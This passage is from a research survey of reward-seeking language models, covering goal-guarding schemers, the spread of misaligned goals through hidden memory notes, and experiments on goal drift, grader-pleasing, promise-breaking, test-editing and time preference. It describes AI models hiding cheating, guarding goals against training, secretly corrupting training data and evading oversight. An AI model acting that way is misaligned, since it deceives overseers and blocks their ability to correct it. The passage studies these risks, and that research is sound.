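One of the paper's examples is a method called confessions. After a model finishes a task, the developers ask it, in a separate episode, to explain honestly what it did, and they reward it for honesty. A bounded reward-seeker that cheated on the task will admit it, because the earlier reward belongs to another episode. A wide reward-seeker may hide the cheating, because it would get less reward in the future if the developers fixed the flaw it exploited. But hiding the cheating lowers its score on the confession, so training adjusts it away from that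 choice.

Shared programming projects could have the same effect. Suppose a model ranks its options by its own reward plus w times the reward of other copies. It can neglect its own part of a project, losing 1 unit, to help another copy gain 5. It helps if 5w is more than 1, or w is above 0.2. Training scores each part of the project separately, so the model gets less reward whenever it helps, and training lowers w. This stops once w is below 0.2, because the model then behaves just like one that doesn't care about the other copies. To lower w below 0.01, training would need cases where the other copy gained more than 100 for the same 1-unit loss.

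With the same numbers, a model might not resist a gradual change. Suppose something it reads partway through an episode raises w from 0.1 to 0.15. The model still does the same things, so it loses no reward and has no reason to object. If w then goes from 0.19 to 0.21, the model starts to help. By the values it had at 0.19, helping loses 1 unit and gains 0.95, a net loss of only 0.05. A model that jumped straight from zero to 0.21 would lose a full unit by its original values. So the model's own resistance weakens as it drifts. Training would still penalize it by the full unit each time it helped, but in deployment without training, only that weakening resistance opposes the drift.

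Woodruff and Mallen argue that bounded and wide reward-seekers have nearly the same motivation, so a small change can turn one into the other. This makes it easier to narrow a wide goal during training, but also easier for notes from other copies to widen a narrow one during deployment.

### The case for each kind of reward-seeker

A wide reward-seeker could also survive training through goal-guarding. It would confess honestly and leave the other copies to do their own work, so that training didn't change its goal and it could seek reward more widely later. It already knows much of what it needs for this, because it has to understand how its developers score it. If the wide goal developed first, it also has the advantage of already being in place. A wide reward-seeker also has a motive to look good in the developers' tests before release, whereas a bounded one doesn't care whether anyone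 deploys it.

But Woodruff and Mallen think a wide reward-seeker is less likely to protect its goal than other schemers are. A model whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any during training, so it gives up little by waiting. A wide reward-seeker is constantly tempted to cover for another copy, because doing so gets it some of what it wants immediately. Each time it gives in, training has another chance to change it. It might also care about every copy's reward but only for the next few days, in which case it has no reason to protect its goal from changes that take longer.

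Bounded reward-seekers have a few advantages over any schemer. They don't spend effort thinking about the future when doing so wouldn't change their actions, and they don't lose reward by wrongly concluding that training is over. A schemer may also pass up an obvious exploit for fear that the developers will notice.

Considering only these three kinds of reward-seeker, Woodruff and Mallen tentatively give these estimates for models that developers will deploy in the near future:

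| Kind of reward-seeker | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Bounded by the episode | 55% |
| Wider, and guards its goal | 25% |
| Wider, and doesn't guard its goal | 20% |

Woodruff and Mallen favor the bounded kind because they doubt that near-future models can guard their goals well, think a model's idea of itself is easy to change, and expect at least some interaction between training episodes. Their estimates are judgments, but they name several things that experiments could measure, such as whether a model whose goal and strategy fail together tends to change the goal or the strategy.

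The estimates also describe models at the end of training, and Woodruff and Mallen warn that bounded goals may not last through deployment. The bounded kind is estimated at only 55 percent, so if a bounded reward-seeker had more than about a one-in-eleven chance of becoming a wide one during deployment, the two wider kinds together would be more likely.

### How one copy's goal could reach the others

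An odd conclusion that a model reaches in one conversation does little harm if nothing from that conversation is saved. It matters more if the model has long-term memory, which carries information from one task to many later ones. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) explains how a goal might spread this way. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by imitation.

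In its main example, a model dislikes something about how its developers treat AIs. Usually it responds in small, short-sighted ways, such as replacing meaningless filler in another AI's input with something more pleasant. But now and then it leaves a note about the issue in a memory that humans can't read. Later copies read the note, care a little more and leave notes of their own. Eventually a copy might care enough to secretly corrupt the data used to train future models.

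The first copy to adopt an ambitious goal might do so for many reasons. Redwood Research's May essay mentions chance, reflection, and tasks so large that they seem to permit large effects on the world. A copy might also hide a mistake, then have to hide the cover-up, until it has a lot to lose if anyone finds out.

A copy with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit other copies to that goal. It might leave messages in memory files, workplace chats or shared code, or influence the data developers later use to train the model. A copy that wants only reward on its current episode has no comparable reason to spread its goal, because it doesn't care whether other copies get reward.

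Goals can also spread without any model planning it. Redwood Research notes that a model may simply continue a pattern in its input. Redwood's example of an odd trait spreading during deployment is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* adds that a model might pass such a trait to another model without acquiring it itself.

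### Why one occurrence might be enough

A change that is very rare in any one conversation may be almost certain to happen in at least one of many. Suppose one conversation in a million leads a copy to adopt a long-term goal, and the model has a million independent conversations a day. The chance of at least one such change is about 63 percent on the first day and 99.9 percent within a week. If the developers had tested the model on 10,000 similar conversations before release, they would have had only about a 1 percent chance of seeing one.

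Whether the goal then spreads depends on R, the average number of other copies that each affected copy influences. If R is 0.5, each first occurrence leads to an average of two affected copies, including the first. If R is 0.9, the average is ten. In both cases the spread from each first occurrence eventually stops, though new first occurrences keep appearing.

If R is above 1, the goal can keep spreading, but it may still die out early by chance. When R is 1.1 and the number of copies influenced by each copy with the goal follows a Poisson distribution, a single first occurrence has about an 18 percent chance of starting a spread that lasts. With ten separate first occurrences, the chance is about 86 percent. One occurrence might therefore be enough, but the number of occurrences matters less than whether R is above 1.

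### Whether deployment favors long-term goals

The main objection to this account, from the commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, is in effect that R will be low. The commenter thinks selection among written memories will be milder than reinforcement learning, and expects the habits that spread in the near future to be ones already visible in training, such as careless work and cheating on tests.

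The commenter also sees a trade-off between the strength of selection and the length of time it covers. Developers who keep the memories that prove useful on six-month projects can complete only two rounds of selection a year. Choosing memories after each day's work allows hundreds of rounds but favors memories that help within a day. Memories that take longer to prove useful would tend to lose to ones that spread faster.

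Mallen replied that a deployed model has more reason than a model in training to think about what happens after its task. A training task disappears when it ends, but in deployment, later copies of the model will continue the same project. Suppose a model has the job of making AI systems easier to oversee, and finds a way to get a high score without doing so. If it does the honest work, training may replace it with a version that cheats. So it might take the high score itself, to protect its own goals and keep the project going as intended. That would be a step toward scheming, even though it began as concern for the task.

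Another participant added that copies may spend months learning separately from different kinds of work and become quite different from one another. Even if most remained harmless, this variety would make it more likely that at least one developed a bad goal and influenced the rest.

The commenter accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment, but doubted that written notes could turn a model into a schemer while its weights stayed fixed. The commenter thought that even a deliberate search would probably not find notes that did this to the models of the time. Memories in a form that people can't read, or further training on what the copies had written, might be more dangerous, but the commenter thought it was hard to predict how models would behave with memory systems that didn't exist yet.

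Redwood Research also thought this kind of spread quite unlikely in the models available when it wrote. It largely agreed with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos, which argued that someone would soon notice if the model tried to spread a goal, because it was not good enough at carrying out long secret plans. But Redwood expected this obstacle to disappear soon. It doubted that early failures would give developers reliable warning, because a copy with a bad goal and no good opportunity to spread it might not try.

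## Experiments on language models

Researchers have measured how language models revise their plans, how firmly they hold to assigned goals, whether they care what gets rewarded, and how they weigh sooner rewards against later ones. No published experiment appears to have let a model with a confirmed short horizon reflect and then measured its horizon again.

### From long tasks to changed priorities

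*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) described how skill at long tasks could lead a model to re-examine its goals. A model on a long task works from a stack of plans, with its broadest aim at the top and its current step at the bottom. When a step fails, the model has to "step back" and choose again from higher in the stack. It wastes time working out the same plan again if it steps back too early, or pursuing a plan it will abandon anyway if it waits too long. Ideally, it steps back as soon as rethinking some level of the stack would change what it does next.

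A model that learned this rule in a general form would also apply it to its highest aim. If that aim wouldn't survive examination, examining it would change what the model does next, so under the rule the model should examine it. A coin collector that had become good at dropping failed plans for finding coins might then ask why it wanted coins before minute ten. Soares's argument about research is similar, but this version gives a criterion that researchers can measure.

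People are a partial counterexample, since they may drop a failing approach to a proof within minutes but stay for years in a career they would leave if they thought about it. But careers rarely fail outright, whereas difficult research fails often, and repeated failure leads to questions about higher-level goals.

Lucassen and colleagues ran three experiments on OpenAI models. In one, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solved quadratic equations, starting by factoring and switching to the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers interrupted each solution at intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 answered yes more often just before it switched, as the rule predicts, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The evidence is rough. Different wordings of the question produced quite different answers, and the researchers had to choose a wording arbitrarily. They also meant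 to use only equations that can't be factored, but two sample solutions in the paper are for equations that can.

In another experiment, four models chose repeatedly among three slot machines with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, no version of GPT-4 was consistently best, and none of the models reliably settled on the best machine.

The last experiment is the closest to reflection on values. The researchers drew six cards from the game Dominion and asked GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 which of each pair it would rather have. They looked for circular preferences, like those of the traveler in Omohundro's example, and found far fewer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5-turbo. When GPT-4 was shown one of its circular preferences and asked whether to remove it, it chose to remove it every time under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

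The paper's abstract reports that preference instability grew with capability, but this fits only GPT-4's readiness to remove circular preferences. GPT-4's preferences were more consistent to begin with. A readiness to repair inconsistencies would threaten a sliding time window more than a fixed end date. A ranking of game cards is a judgment about how to win, so revising it is more like correcting a mistake than giving up a goal.

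### Goals that drift during a task

If long tasks made models question their goals, they might abandon assigned goals partway through. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models manage a fictional investment firm's portfolio. In the most relevant version, the model's main goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It first had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 simulated quarters, as a temporary goal that served the main one, and then return to cutting emissions.

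The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, separately for buying the wrong stocks and for failing to sell them. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after about 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. But in the hardest condition, which added messages urging it to keep pursuing profit, it scored 0.72 for failing to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, without any such messages.

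Follow-up tests suggest that reflection played little part in this result, although it looks like a temporary goal lasting past its time limit. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, the models drifted much less. When they replaced the models' earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. The models seem to have been continuing the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

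In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. When the only pressure came from messages, all of them kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. When they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the experiment. A model can therefore pick up a goal from another model's record without being given any argument for it, which bears on the worry that goals could spread through shared memory.

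In a further test, the researchers changed the instructions midway from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version that reasons before it answers usually switched. Reasoning made the model follow its current instructions more closely in this case, which is mild evidence against the idea that long tasks lead to changed priorities, at least for these models and tasks.

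In both studies, the models got their goals from a prompt, and developers train models to follow prompts. As Arike and colleagues acknowledge, a goal acquired in training might behave differently. An episode-bounded preference would be acquired in training.

### Whether a model cares what gets rewarded

The best evidence about goals from training comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models change their behavior according to what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. A model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers needed cases where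 the grader rewards something else.

They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and an OpenAI leadership that prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops).

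A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test.

They applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

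In a second set of documents, honesty conflicted with finishing the task, because the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

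Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose less, from 2 to 15.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks is rewarded, but they don't show how long its horizon is. A model that wants reward only on the current episode, one that wants reward for all its copies, and a schemer could all break the promise 87 percent of the time in one condition and 9 percent in the other. Højmark and colleagues deliberately group models that want approval for its own sake with models that use it to protect another goal. Most of their tasks were short, and the trend over training comes from a single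 run.

### Training with a short horizon

Researchers at Google DeepMind have limited how far ahead training itself looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent cheating that takes several steps, such as preparing an easy test and then passing it. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," adjusts it to increase only

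rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. In Carlsmith's terms, each step becomes its own incentivized episode.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, and it scored well in training but badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it got less reward in training but did better on the separate tests, because writing easy tests no longer earned it reward at the first step.

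In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. Using nationality would have raised its reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. With MONA, nationality didn't affect its decisions. But the hinting returned when approval was based on the score a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the task.

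Limiting the horizon in training does not test whether a model would keep a short horizon. The word "myopic" in MONA describes the training rule, and the model's goals may differ. The overseer rewards actions that look useful for the future, so training might even favor a model that cares about the future. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the training incentive for cheating over several steps but doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat, since its character might lead it to. Their experiments did not give the models a chance to reconsider their goals or change themselves.

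### How models weigh sooner and later rewards

Several studies have asked models to choose between money now and money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and the fit improved as models got larger. If these choices reflect real preferences, larger models discount the future in the way that gave Miller and Yampolskiy's agent a reason to rewrite itself.

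*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found less orderly preferences when it had models choose between a smaller sum today and $25, $55 or $85 later. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the extra money increased or the delay shortened.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured language models' impatience with a questionnaire designed for people. Its scoring assumes that an amount A received after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now, so a higher k means more impatience. For people k was about 0.013, and for the models it was below 0.005. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now to a person and at least $87 to a model.

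When reasoning step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters became more impatient and one with 8 billion became more patient. This is one of the few direct measurements of how reasoning affects time preference. However, both models are small, and reasoning about a money question is very different from reflecting on whether to keep a goal.

The same study tested whether models respect a deadline. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading ones, such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. A model that can't tell that a payment will miss a deadline can't reliably act on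 a preference limited to its current episode, even if training gave it one.

Questionnaires of this kind may also measure what models have learned about people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained its choice as a common human pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. The models also receive no money, and a delay of several months differs from the end of an episode.

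### What changes after long reasoning or self-editing

A model's apparent values can depend on how much it writes. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values models expressed in short answers to everyday dilemmas with those they expressed in answers containing up to 20 arguments. How well the two agreed depended heavily on the number of arguments. A researcher who asked for a quick choice before reflection and an essay afterwards might therefore mistake the effect of the longer format for a change in values.

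Values that a model brings up in its reasoning may also have no effect on its answer. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o often brought up power, achievement and stimulation while reasoning but took no stance on them in its reply. Values concerned with other people carried over from reasoning to reply more consistently. If a model mentioned the distant future while reflecting, that alone wouldn't show that the model would give up anything for the sake of that future.

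The experiment closest to self-modification is *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions, keeping only its saved code and notes between sessions. Some runs started with a statement of values that favored bold changes, and others with one that favored caution. When the model could edit the statement, the bold runs scored lower and the cautious runs scored higher than matching runs with fixed values. A test of horizons would need the same comparison with fixed values, but these values were about how to write code, and the researchers did not measure how far ahead the model cared.

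In *Layered Mutability*, GPT-4.1 mini answered questions under its original self-description, under an edited one, and under the edited one with memories that had built up while that description was in use. In a fourth condition, the experimenter restored the original description but kept the memories, to see whether the original behavior would return. The model didn't choose the edit, so the study tests whether a change lasts, not whether a model would want it.

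### An experiment that would test the question

A direct test could use a game in which a model earns points in each episode and can sometimes give up points so that the next episode gets more. Researchers would reward only the current episode's points and offer many such trades, so that caring about later episodes would lower the model's reward. They should use a policy-gradient method, since Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning could teach agents to give points away. They should also keep some kinds of trade out of training, such as selling tools that the next episode needs, because the model might otherwise learn only to refuse one familiar offer.

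Researchers could then confirm the short horizon by offering the model 1 point now against x points in the next episode and raising x until it accepted the later points. If it switched at x = 50, it would be giving later points about 1/50 the weight of current ones, and if it still refused at x = 1,000, the weight would be below 1/1,000. Some choices should affect only later points, because a tiny long-term goal might show up only when the model can act on it without giving up current points. In these choices, a model with no such goal should pick the larger later sum about half the time if the researchers keep changing the order of the options.

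At this stage, the researchers should rule out other explanations. They should tell the model what it did in the previous episode, so that it can't treat its current choice as evidence of what it did then, and check that it understands the deadline. They should also start offering trades early in training, before the model knows enough about its situation to hide a long-term goal.

The researchers would then divide copies of the model into groups and offer them all the same trades again afterwards.

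| Group | What happens between the two rounds | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The model thinks at length about what it wants and why | Tests whether reflection changes the horizon |
| Self-editing | The model may rewrite instructions that later episodes will read | Tests whether it chooses a different horizon for its successors |
| Unrelated work | The model solves math problems of the same total length | A long context may change behavior by itself |
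| Borrowed reflection | The model reads another model's reflections | It may simply continue a pattern in the text |
| No break | The second round follows immediately | Repeating the questions may change the answers |

The effect of reflection is the change in the reflection group minus the change in the unrelated-work group. If the weight on later points rises from 0.001 to 0.05 after reflection and to 0.04 after math problems, reflection accounts for only 0.01 of the increase. Researchers could check that the trades can detect a longer horizon by deliberately producing one in another group. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B toward long-term answers by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity, which multiplied the odds of such answers by about 3.4.

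In the self-editing group, the model should sometimes lose a point for changing the instructions and sometimes lose nothing. A model that cares only about its current episode should never give up a point to lengthen its successors' horizon, and should have no consistent preference when it would lose nothing. A model with a small long-term goal should lengthen the horizon whenever doing so loses no points and would lead to enough points later. The researchers could then delete the edited instructions and offer the trades again. If the short horizon returned, the longer one had come from the instructions and not from the model's parameters.

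Finally, the experiment needs many runs, because even one changed copy might influence others. If reflection lengthened the horizon in 5 percent of runs, 20 runs would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one case. If it did so in one run in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.
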